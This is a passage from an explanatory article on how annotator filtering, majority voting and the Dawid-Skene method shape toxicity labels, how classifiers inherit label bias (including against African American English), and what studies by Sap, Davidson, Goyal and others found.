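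Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three filters of this type:

- The simplest calculates Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between each annotator and every other annotator, then averages the results.
- CrowdTruth scores annotators on their agreement with one another and with the combined label, but gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items.
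- MACE assumes that every item has a correct answer. It estimates how often each annotator gives that answer and how often they fall back on a personal habit, such as always clicking "no".

The researchers ranked annotators by each score and removed them from the bottom up. To check the results, they needed datasets whose creators had identified low-effort annotators but kept their answers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. One was DICES-350, a version of the DICES chatbot-safety data, in which 123 annotators each rated all 350 items. Its creators had marked 19 of them as low-effort. The other was a survey of Mechanical Turk workers about their jobs, in which 207 people answered 16 questions and 40 were marked as low-effort.

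In DICES, 85 per cent of annotators were honest, as were 81 per cent of the survey workers, so a filter that removes nobody classifies those shares correctly. On DICES, kappa and MACE beat this baseline only when they removed fewer than 10 per cent of annotators, and they did best at 2 to 4 per cent, or no more than about five people. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the baseline. On the survey, no filter beat the baseline at any cutoff. Removing a low-effort worker raises accuracy by as much as removing an honest one lowers it, so at least half the people each filter removed from the survey were honest.

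Under every filter, removing more than about 5 per cent of people also moved the average labels away from those of the honest annotators. The filters generally reduced the variety of answers too, and CrowdTruth reduced it most.

The filters failed partly because low-effort annotators answered less randomly than the filters' designers expected. Most were indistinguishable from honest annotators by their labels alone, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees fairly well with everybody. Fleisig and colleagues confirmed this by adding simulated annotators to the data. All three filters were good at finding those who answered at random. Kappa and CrowdTruth missed those who always gave the most common answer, while MACE caught them in DICES but not in the survey.

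Two datasets are limited evidence for a general rule, and the original researchers may have wrongly marked some honest people as low-effort. Fleisig and colleagues also did not test whether the filters removed more people from particular social groups. But if a dissenting view is more common in one group, a filter that penalises dissent will tend to remove members of that group. Pei and Jurgens used MACE to exclude annotators when they built POPQUORN, so the evidence on demographics in the previous section may be missing some real differences between groups.

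### Majority voting

The developer must then turn the remaining votes into one label, usually by majority vote. Oesterling and colleagues object that this treats all disagreement alike, whatever its cause. Annotators who misread the task need better training, and an ambiguous rule needs rewriting, but when annotators' values differ, someone has to decide whose views should count.

Voting works well against independent errors. If each annotator has a 70 per cent chance of giving the correct answer, a majority of three is correct 78 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent. With enough annotators, the figure approaches 100 per cent. But when people disagree because they hold different views, voting amplifies the more common view in the same way.

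Suppose a developer draws annotators independently from a large pool. Three-quarters of the pool belong to a group whose members call a certain comment toxic with probability 0.7. The other quarter belong to a group whose members do so with probability 0.1. The chance that a single vote is "toxic" is

$$p = 0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.55$$

With an odd number *n* of votes, the chance that the majority says "toxic" is

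$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Who votes | Chance that the stored label is "toxic" |
|---|---|
| One annotator from the pool | 55% |
| Five annotators from the pool | 59% |
| 101 annotators from the pool | about 84% |
| Five annotators from the smaller group only | under 1% |

If 55 per cent of an annotator pool's votes favour one of two labels, a majority vote of 1,001 would choose that label more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Collecting more votes makes the final label more likely to match the pool's majority view, but not more neutral. The stored label would look almost certain even though 45 per cent of the pool's votes went the other way.

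The result also depends heavily on recruitment. If the larger group made up 60 per cent of the pool instead of 75, *p* would fall to 0.46, and a majority of 101 annotators would label the comment "toxic" only about 21 per cent of the time. The two outcomes are equally likely when that group makes up two-thirds of the pool. A moderate change in who signs up can therefore reverse the usual label for comments of this kind.

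### The Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rates together with the correct labels, and many later methods build on it.

The method describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the annotator gives each answer for each true label. For a toxicity task, the four entries show how often the annotator labels toxic comments toxic or harmless, and how often they label harmless comments toxic or harmless. The true labels are unknown at the start, so the method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the matrices.

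Let $t_{jk}$ be the current probability that the true label of item *j* is *k*. Its starting value is the share of the item's annotators who chose *k*, so if three out of five say "toxic", the starting probability of "toxic" is 0.6.

The next step treats these probabilities as correct and uses them to estimate the matrices. The chance that annotator *i* answers *l* when the true label is *k* is

$$\theta^{(i)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_{j:\,y_{ij}=l} t_{jk}}{\sum_{j} t_{jk}}$$

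where $y_{ij}$ is the annotator's answer and both sums cover only items that the annotator labelled. The average of $t_{jk}$ over all items gives $s_k$, the overall share of label *k*.

The calculation then updates the label probabilities using the matrices:

$$t_{jk} \propto s_k \prod_i \theta^{(i)}_{k\,y_{ij}}$$

For each possible label, the calculation multiplies that label's overall share by the chance that each annotator would have answered as they did if the label were true. It rescales the results to add up to 1, then returns to the matrices and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing much. The developer stores the most probable label.

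This method handles some low-effort annotators well. Someone who always clicks "not toxic" is equally likely to give that answer whether the comment is toxic or harmless. Their vote therefore multiplies the probability of each label by the same number and doesn't affect the result, whereas in a majority vote it would count in full.

When the same annotators are outvoted each time, majority voting leaves their disagreement out of the final labels. Suppose five annotators label 100 comments. They all agree that 30 are toxic and 30 are harmless. The remaining 40 contain friendly swearing, and the same three annotators call all of them toxic while the other two call them harmless. Majority voting labels all 40 toxic.

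The 40 disputed comments start with a 0.6 probability of being toxic. In the first set of matrices, the three annotators who voted toxic flag 35 per cent of harmless comments, and the two who voted harmless miss 44 per cent of toxic ones. When the calculation updates the labels, the three votes outweigh the two, and the probability that the disputed comments are toxic rises to 0.85. The three then look more accurate and the two less accurate, and another round raises the probability to 0.99. In the end, the three have perfect scores, and the two appear to miss 40 out of 70 toxic comments, or 57 per cent.

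These scores also affect other items. Suppose another comment with friendly swearing goes to both annotators in the minority but only one of the three in the majority. A plain majority vote would label it harmless, two to one. The Dawid-Skene method would label it toxic, because the annotator who flagged it appears never to flag harmless comments and the other two appear to miss toxic ones often.

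The method assumes that each item has one true label and that, given this label, annotators make errors independently. The second assumption fails when two annotators share a view of swearing. The matrix also cannot record that someone disagrees only about one topic or dialect. The calculation does not show that the three annotators in the majority were right about swearing. If three of the five had found it harmless, the other two would have received the poor scores.

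### Whose votes the stored label loses

In *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018) measured how well majority labels matched individual judgments of 159,686 Wikipedia comments, each with about ten votes. After removing 50 suspected low-effort workers, they found that only 0.09 per cent of annotators, or about four people out of 4,301, always agreed with the majority. This test is very strict because a single slip or honest disagreement was enough to fail it, and each annotator judged about 370 comments if they shared the work evenly.

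Balayn and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the majority labels and tested it on a sample that gave contested comments more weight. It matched 76 per cent of majority labels but only 70 per cent of individual judgments. Some gap is unavoidable, because a model that gives one answer per comment can't agree with two people who disagree. The errors were concentrated among the annotators who most often disagreed with the majority. Training on the individual votes raised both figures by one percentage point. For frequent dissenters, they had more success with a model that also took account of who was judging.

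Neither result shows whether the dissenters came from particular social groups. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) looked at this more directly in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*. Across eight tasks in three datasets, they calculated the kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels for the same items. For labelling disgust in text, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. For sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481 annotators. The researchers acknowledge that some of these annotators may have been careless. But each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority, which inflated the agreement scores, possibly by a good deal in the sentiment data, where each text had only about four votes.

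Only the sentiment dataset had the information needed to compare groups. Average kappa with the majority label was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators (*p* = 0.03). Differences by gender and politics were not significant. The racial gap is about a fifth of the standard deviation between annotators, so the two groups overlap heavily. The test seems to include about 2,390 observations, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. If Prabhakaran and colleagues counted some people more than once, the evidence for a racial gap is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The evidence that majority labels fit many individuals badly does not depend on that test.

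## How a classifier learns the bias in its labels

Training fits a classifier to the labels in its data, even when they differ from the standard the developer intended. If annotators mislabel harmless items as harmful more often for one group than for another, the classifier will tend to give the first group's items higher harm scores.

### One threshold, two standards

Suppose a classifier can't tell certain items apart, so it gives them all the same score *s*, and annotators called a share *q* of them toxic. Training adjusts the score to reduce a penalty, usually the log loss, whose average over these items is

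$$L(s) = -q \log s - (1-q)\log(1-s)$$

The slope of this function is zero when $q/s = (1-q)/(1-s)$, which happens only at *s* = *q*. Given enough data, the score therefore estimates the chance that annotators will call an item toxic.

That chance can differ from *p*, the chance that the item is toxic by the chosen standard, such as the judgment of in-group annotators. Suppose annotators recognise all toxic items but mislabel a share *r* of the harmless items from group B. An item from group B can then get the label "toxic" because it is toxic, with probability *p*, or because it is harmless and an annotator mislabels it, with probability *r*(1 − *p*). The learned score is the sum:

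$$s = p + r(1-p)$$

If *r* is 0.3, an item with a *p* of 0.35 scores 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.545, and a deployer that removes everything above 0.5 will remove it. The same item from group A, whose items annotators label correctly, scores 0.35 and stays up. Setting the score to 0.5 and solving for *p* gives the threshold that group B really faces:

$$p = \frac{0.5 - r}{1 - r} = \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.29$$

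The deployer's single threshold removes group B's comments once they are 29 per cent likely to be toxic, but group A's only once they are 50 per cent likely.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general version, in which annotators also miss some toxic items and both error rates can vary from item to item. If annotators miss a share *m* of toxic items, the score becomes (1 − *m*)*p* + *r*(1 − *p*). Missed toxicity matters most when the items are attacks on a group. With *m* at 0.3 and *r* at zero, an attack has to be 71 per cent likely to count as toxic before the deployer removes it. If annotators overrate the toxicity of a group's own speech and underrate the toxicity of attacks on it, the group can have harmless posts removed while the attacks stay up. Sap and colleagues found roughly this pattern of ratings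 among conservative annotators, though in two separate experiments.

Raising the removal threshold reduces the first kind of damage. If the deployer removes only comments that score above 0.8, group B's effective threshold is 0.71, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 21 percentage points to 9. With a threshold below 0.3, the deployer would remove everything group B writes, because none of its comments can score less than *r*.

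Within group B, a higher *p* still means a higher score, so the classifier ranks that group's comments correctly. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) uses this property. When label errors don't depend on the text, a classifier trained on the faulty labels makes the same decisions as one trained on correct labels, if someone adjusts its threshold. With two groups and two error rates, however, no single threshold gives the same decisions, because the group B comment with a *p* of 0.35 outranks a group A comment with a *p* of 0.5.

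### When random errors cancel out

Now suppose that annotators make mistakes at the same rate *e* in both directions. The learned score is (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*), and *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that subtracting one half from it gives

$$s - 0.5 = (1 - 2e)(p - 0.5)$$

As long as *e* is below one half, the errors move every score *s* towards 0.5 but never past it, so *s* and *p* are on the same side of 0.5. With *e* at 0.3, the comment with a *p* of 0.35 scores 0.44 and stays up. Menon and colleagues prove that *s* and *p* remain on the same side even if some items are mislabelled more often than others. A group whose comments are simply harder to label is therefore not at a disadvantage, at least at a threshold of 0.5.

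The result fails at any other threshold. Suppose annotators mislabel 5 per cent of group A's comments and 20 per cent of group B's, in both directions, and the deployer removes comments that score above 0.8. Group A's comments reach that score when *p* is 0.83. Group B's reach it only when *p* is 1 and never exceed it, so even its most abusive comments stay up. At a threshold of 0.3, group B is at a disadvantage, because the deployer removes its comments when *p* is above 0.17 but removes group A's only when *p* is above 0.28. Random error can thus have the same effect as annotator bias if it is more common for one group.

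The proof also assumes plenty of data and a classifier flexible enough to represent the real pattern. Menon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some simple linear classifiers can do little better than guessing even when the label errors are symmetric.

### What gives the group away

Nobody usually tells a classifier who wrote a comment, so it can treat group B differently only if something in the text points to group B. Let *g* be the chance, judging by the text, that a comment comes from group B. If the same text is equally likely to be toxic whoever wrote it, the score becomes

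$$s = p + r g (1-p)$$

For the comment with a *p* of 0.35, the score passes 0.5 only when *g* is above 0.77. If the text contains no clue to the author's group and one comment in eight comes from group B, the comment scores 0.37 whoever wrote it, so the bias affects all authors slightly.

Annotators, like the classifier, usually see only the text, so any spelling, name or topic that led them to mislabel a comment is usually available to the classifier too. The main exceptions would be cases where annotators saw something the classifier doesn't receive, such as a profile picture, or where the classifier is too crude to detect these clues.

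*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) offers a possible example from a task in which the correct answer is known. People had described events that made them feel a particular emotion, and the dataset's creators removed the word for that emotion. Five annotators then labelled each description with one of seven emotions. Across 1,001 descriptions, 27.8 per cent of the labels on men's descriptions were wrong, compared with 23.6 per cent on women's. Emotion classifiers also make more errors on texts by men, and the paper suggests that they may have learned this from annotators. It does not trace the classifiers' errors back to annotators' errors, though, and men's descriptions may simply have contained fewer clues, which would mislead both.

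Classifiers can also treat groups differently even when every label is correct. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2018 finding by Dixon and colleagues that words for social groups become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in abusive training examples. Suppose 70 per cent of the training comments that contain the word "gay" are abusive. A classifier that can't distinguish an insult from a plain mention will score both at 0.7. A high false positive rate for a group therefore doesn't prove annotator bias.

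### From a slim majority to every time

Removing comments that score above a threshold exaggerates any bias in the labels. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators call a certain phrase toxic, and the developer trains on their individual votes rather than the majority label. The classifier learns to score the phrase 0.55, so a deployer who sets the threshold at 0.5 removes it every time. A phrase that 45 per cent of annotators call toxic always stays up. Moderators from the same pool, each judging one comment, would have removed the first phrase 55 per cent of the time and the second 45 per cent.

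The same thing happens to mislabelled items. If 1,000 comments from group B all look alike to the classifier and have a *p* of 0.35, 650 of them are harmless. With *r* at 0.3, annotators mislabel 195 of those 650. The classifier scores all 1,000 comments at 0.545, and the deployer removes them all, including the 650 harmless ones.

A classifier scores higher on accuracy if it always follows the majority of annotators than if it reproduces their split. If 55 per cent of annotators flag a phrase, a classifier that always flags it agrees with 55 per cent of their votes. One that flags it at random 55 per cent of the time agrees with only 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5 per cent. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves a related result for a family of linear classifiers. Even the best possible classifier can predict one label more often than it occurs in the data, and in some cases any attempt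 to prevent this makes the classifier less accurate.

Taking a majority vote before training adds to the effect. By the earlier calculation, a majority of 101 annotators would call this phrase toxic about 84 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on such labels would score it at 0.84, so even a cautious deployer with a threshold of 0.8 would remove it.

### When the test labels share the bias

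Developers usually test a classifier on items held back from the same labelling project, so the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. Of the 1,000 comments from group B, 545 are labelled toxic, 350 correctly and 195 by mistake. Suppose the developer compares the biased classifier with a corrected one that leaves the 195 mislabelled comments up.

| Classifier | Correct by the stored labels | Correct by the chosen standard |
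|---|---|---|
| Biased, removes all 1,000 | 54.5% | 35% |
| Corrected, removes none | 45.5% | 65% |

The correction nearly doubles the share of right decisions, but the test shows a loss of nine percentage points, so a developer who trusts the test would reject the correction.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, found this kind of reversal with real annotators. They used 1,471 tweets, each labelled as offensive or not by about ten annotators. To create a worst case, they took each tweet's label from the annotator whose accuracy differed most between tweets in African American English and other tweets. They then trained a classifier on increasing numbers of these labels. When tested against the same kind of labels, the classifier was less accurate on the other tweets, and the gap closed as the training data grew. When tested against a separate set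 of labels that the researchers treated as correct, it was less accurate on tweets in African American English, and the gap widened. More data brings the classifier's score closer to the labels annotators would give, which helps only if those labels are correct.

The "correct" labels in this experiment were themselves majority votes by crowd workers, although those workers were told to judge the context rather than particular words. Li and colleagues stress that the data alone can't establish label bias. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about predictions of reoffending, where the available data cover only rearrests. Without further assumptions, these data generally can't rule out even extreme patterns of hidden offences.

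Comparing groups by the same labels doesn't solve the problem, as the earlier example of false positive rates showed. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example in which group A's labels are all correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. Measured against the stored labels, their classifier finds half of the positive items in each group, so it looks fair. But it actually finds half of group A's positive items and two-thirds of group B's when measured against the correct labels.

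A classifier also looks more accurate when it is tested against majority labels than against individual annotators' judgments, as Balayn and colleagues' test showed. The toxicity model in *Venire* (2024), a system for sending contested comments to panels of moderators, matched 86.9 per cent of majority labels in one large dataset but 81.9 per cent of individual annotators' judgments.

### Classifiers trained on different groups' labels

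If classifiers learn the standards of the people who labelled their data, then classifiers trained on different groups' labels for the same comments should behave differently. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) tested this with men's and women's labels in *Like trainer, like bot?*. They used Wikipedia comments that had each been rated for toxicity by ten workers, and trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a mixture.

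Women had rated comments slightly less toxic on average, but the classifiers barely differed. Those trained on men's ratings caught 46 per cent of the comments that men considered toxic and 42 per cent of those that women did. For classifiers trained on women's ratings, the figures were 47 and 43 per cent. Both kinds matched women's judgments less well than men's, so training on women's ratings did not remove the gap, possibly because each comment had fewer female annotators than male ones. The researchers drew ten ratings per comment for each sex, with repeats, so the women's averages came from fewer people and were probably noisier.

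Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, extended the method to first language, age and education, using Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. They kept only comments that at least six annotators from each group had labelled, which left between 2,547 and 8,478 comments depending on the characteristic. For each group, they trained 20 classifiers on labels from six randomly chosen members. They trained a control set of classifiers on labels from three members of each group. The table gives average F1 scores (maximum 1) on test labels from both groups combined.

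| Characteristic | Trained on one group | Trained on the other | Trained on both | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men: 0.829 | Women: 0.838 | 0.848 | 0.83 |
| First language | English: 0.816 | Another: 0.764 | 0.772 | 0.001 |
| Age | Under 30: 0.863 | Over 30: 0.883 | 0.879 | under 0.001 |
| Education | High school or less: 0.873 | More: 0.839 | 0.850 | under 0.001 |

Gender again made no detectable difference, but the other three characteristics did. Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that native speakers are generally better at recognising personal attacks, and that labels from a balanced mix of annotators still don't serve every group equally.

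Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' test labels better (0.818) than classifiers trained on non-native speakers' labels did (0.786). Similarly, the classifiers trained on the labels of the over-30s and of the less educated group did better than their counterparts on both groups' test labels. These scores cast some doubt on the idea that the classifiers had learned different standards, because each should then have predicted its own group's labels best. Instead, one group's labels in each pair seem to have produced a better classifier overall. The very small *p*-values are weak evidence that new annotators would produce the same gap, because they come from comparing 20 classifiers with 20 others, all trained on the same comments with labels from the same limited pool of annotators.

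Unlike the previous two studies, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) recruited some annotators from the groups mentioned in the comments. It used three separate pools of US annotators. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ and the third was neither. Five people from each pool labelled each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments were chosen because they mentioned Black people and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

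Overall, the pools differed little. The third pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. On about 12 per cent of comments, though, the third pool's average rating differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the share was about the same when it was compared with the LGBTQ pool. These differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Some would arise by chance between any two groups of five people.

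The researchers trained one classifier on each pool's labels, using the share of annotators who called a comment toxic. They tested the three classifiers and Perspective API on existing datasets. The results below are AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Test set | Neither group | LGBTQ pool | African American pool | Perspective API |
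|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial comments about social groups | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.664 |
| Civil Comments, from news sites | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

Of the three classifiers, the one trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels scored highest on two test sets and lowest on the third. None of the test labels came from annotators chosen for their identity, so a low score could mean either that a classifier had learned a different standard or that it was worse. The paper reports only one classifier per pool, so it is hard to separate the effect of the labels from random variation in training.

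The third pool's classifier gave a score of 0.520 to a comment that supported LGBT people and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin, while the LGBTQ pool's classifier gave it 0.115. A comment mocking the growing list of letters in "LGBTQ" scored 0.337 with the third pool's classifier and 0.656 with the LGBTQ pool's. At a threshold of 0.5, the two classifiers would make opposite decisions about both comments. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the largest disagreements, so they are not typical. The benefits didn't extend to every group. The African American pool's classifier was better than the third pool's at separating harmless comments containing the word "Muslim" from toxic ones without it, but worse for "gay" and "queer".

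Grouping annotators by how they label gives a sharper contrast than grouping them by demographics. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes an experiment that clustered annotators by how often they agreed. Classifiers trained on clusters with low agreement did poorly on labels from other clusters. This result partly follows from the method, since the clusters are based on differences in labelling, but it fits the earlier evidence that demographics explain only a small part of the disagreement between annotators.

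### From stereotypes to classifier errors

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) tried to trace bias from annotators' beliefs to classifiers' mistakes. They first asked 857 US adults to rate eight social groups for warmth and competence, then to label 56 posts about those groups as hate speech or not. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, participants labelled about 3 per cent more of the posts about that group as hate speech. Perceived warmth had no significant effect.

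The second study used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 trained research assistants. The researchers had no ratings of stereotypes from these annotators, so they measured how closely the word for each group was associated with words for competence and warmth in Wikipedia text. The assistants disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups with a "competent" image. But they labelled fewer of those posts as hate speech, the reverse of the first study's result. The researchers suggest that the assistants' training and liberal views may have made them more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or that Gab users wrote more hateful posts about those groups.

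In the third study, the researchers repeatedly trained three kinds of classifier on 80 per cent of the Gab posts and tested them on the rest. All three produced more false positives for groups stereotyped as "cold" or "incompetent". A classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3 per cent of those that mentioned "Buddhist". Missed hate speech showed no consistent pattern across the classifiers.

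The studies don't directly link people's beliefs to the classifiers' errors, because the people in the first study didn't label the data that trained the classifiers. The third study also can't show how much bias the classifiers copied. It counts a false positive when the classifier flagged a post that the majority of research assistants called harmless. If the assistants had wrongly labelled a post as hateful and the classifier had copied them, the test would have counted that as a correct answer. The errors that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured are therefore departures from the labels, of the kind that thresholds and overused identity words can produce. Their results show that these departures follow stereotypes.

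*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* avoids this difficulty by deliberately adding faulty labels, and finds only a small effect. The researchers trained networks to imitate human toxicity labels and stopped training early, so that the networks agreed with the human labels about 95 per cent of the time. They then compared a classifier trained on 46,232 human labels with others that also learned from 878,620 of the networks' labels. About half the time, an unbiased classifier would give a harmless comment that mentions a social group a higher toxicity score than a harmless comment that doesn't. The classifier trained only on human labels exceeded that rate by 17.7 percentage points, and one of those trained on both exceeded it by 18.2. The increase is small, as the formula would suggest with so few faulty labels. Most of the gap was already present with human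 labels alone, and the experiment can't show whether it came from the annotators or from the way people write about these groups.

### Models that recognise the annotator

A classifier can also learn the habits of individual annotators. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three language-understanding datasets in which a few workers had produced most of the examples. These workers wrote the questions or sentences and supplied the answers, so they left more traces of their habits in the data than an annotator who only labels text as toxic.

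Including the writer's identity with each example in a BERT model's input raised its accuracy on all three datasets. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA (science questions), from 82.9 to 84.5 per cent on MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), and from 53.6 to 55.3 per cent on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), though the last gain was not statistically significant. The model could often identify the writer from the text alone. Its F1 scores on this task were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for MNLI, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples.

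Geva and colleagues then tested the model on examples by writers who were not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points for all five sets of less productive writers, compared with a random split of the data. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, it fell in only about half of the cases. To check whether the new writers' examples were just harder, the researchers moved some examples by the most productive writers into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of those writers' examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had been doing worse because it hadn't learned their habits. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed. The researchers recommend using different writers for the training and test data, since a model tested on the writers it was trained on can seem more capable than it is. Separating the writers would not expose a bias that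 both groups share.

More recent language models also seem to learn the labeling patterns of individuals more readily than those of groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on five tasks to predict annotators' labels from descriptions of the annotators that included their demographics. Training improved the predictions, but mostly because the models learned how particular annotators behaved. They learned little about how demographics relate to labels.

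## African American English in toxicity datasets

African American English (AAE) has its own grammar and vocabulary. "He be working out", for example, means that he works out regularly. Some everyday AAE expressions contain words that other speakers treat as swearing. Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent, but it gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless, 95 per cent.

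Sap, Card and colleagues used this pair to introduce *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), a study of how African American English (AAE) comes to be judged toxic. They examined how annotators labeled AAE and how classifiers trained on those labels treated it, then tried to change how annotators judged it. Sap later also led *Annotators with Attitudes*.

### Dialect and labels in two Twitter datasets

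The study used two collections of tweets that many developers had used to train hate speech classifiers. In the 2017 dataset, at least three crowd workers labeled each of 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. In the 2018 dataset, five annotators labeled each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

Neither dataset recorded dialect, so the researchers estimated it from the words in each tweet, using a model that Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with known locations, matched to census data on race. The model estimates how likely a tweet is to be in AAE or "white-aligned" English. That estimate is only a rough guide to the author's race, since many Black Americans don't write in AAE and some people who do aren't Black.

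| Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset: hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 |
| 2017 dataset: offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 |
| 2017 dataset: neither | 4,163 | −0.414 |
| 2018 dataset: hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 |
| 2018 dataset: abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 |
| 2018 dataset: spam | 14,030 | −0.102 |
| 2018 dataset: none of these | 53,851 | −0.307 |

African American English correlates strongly only with the milder labels, "offensive" and "abusive". Sap and colleagues tested whether any single word explained the correlations by removing all tweets containing that word and recalculating. Only one word made much difference. Removing tweets with the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which Black speakers often use in a friendly way, lowered the correlation with "hateful" from 0.141 to 0.047. This test can't rule out that several words together produce the other correlations.

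### What the classifiers did with AAE

The researchers trained a neural network classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had held back. For each label, the table gives the share of tweets that the classifier gave that label when annotators had chosen a different one.

| Classifier's wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset: offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
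| 2017 dataset: neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 2018 dataset: abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 dataset: none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The 46.3 per cent comes from a small part of the AAE tweets. The classifier matched the annotators' labels on 94.3 per cent of all AAE tweets in the test and disagreed on 5.7 per cent, so tweets that annotators had not called offensive can have made up at most 5.7/46.3, or about 12 per cent, of the AAE tweets. Annotators had labelled the rest, at least 88 per cent, offensive. With so few counterexamples, a classifier trained for accuracy will label a tweet offensive when the evidence is unclear.

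As with the Gab posts in the previous section, these false positives are measured against the annotators' labels, so the table leaves out any annotator bias that the classifiers reproduced.

Next, the researchers ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two datasets. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the 2017 classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7 per cent probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5 per cent for white-aligned tweets. The 2018 classifier's average probabilities for "abusive" were 24.6 per cent for AAE tweets and 11.4 per cent for white-aligned tweets.

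A second collection came from 4,132 survey participants who stated their race, including 3,184 white and 374 African American users. The 2017 classifier's averages were 20.0 per cent for African American users and 13.5 per cent for white users, and the 2018 classifier's were 10.8 and 7.4 per cent. The gap by race is narrower than the gap by dialect, as one would expect if the classifiers respond to wording and many Black users seldom write in AAE.

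### How the tweets were chosen

Concluding from these gaps that annotators are biased requires assuming that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. Sap and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote. Even if it holds for Twitter as a whole, it can fail in a dataset whose creators did not pick tweets at random.

For the 2017 dataset, a team led by Davidson searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. The 2018 dataset combined a random sample with negative-sounding tweets that contained Hatebase terms. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) explains that the 2017 search returned too many AAE tweets containing certain Hatebase terms, because those terms are common in AAE and people used them on Twitter far more often than the rest of the list.

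Collecting tweets by searching for particular terms can create a correlation between dialect and offensiveness even if annotators make no mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 1,000 in white-aligned English, and 100 in each group are offensive. The search finds 50 of the offensive AAE tweets but only 25 of the offensive white-aligned ones, plus 10 harmless tweets from each group. In the resulting dataset, 50 of 60 AAE tweets (83 per cent) are offensive, compared with 25 of 35 white-aligned tweets (71 per cent). A classifier trained on this dataset would learn to treat AAE as a sign of offensiveness, even though every label is correct and offensive tweets were equally common in both dialects before the search.

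The correlation between Perspective's scores and AAE also varied by dataset. In December 2018 it was 0.31 in the 2017 dataset and 0.45 in the 2018 dataset, but only 0.06 in 100,000 tweets drawn at random from the larger Twitter collection. The drop is partly mathematical, because a correlation shrinks when AAE tweets and toxic tweets are both rarer.

Davidson and colleagues trained simple word-based classifiers on five datasets, including these two, and applied them to tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE or mostly in white-aligned English. The classifiers assigned AAE tweets to nine of 11 harmful categories more often than white-aligned tweets, to one less often and to one equally often. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset showed the largest gaps. It labelled 17.3 per cent of AAE tweets offensive and 4.9 per cent hate speech, compared with 6.5 and 1.9 per cent of white-aligned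 tweets.

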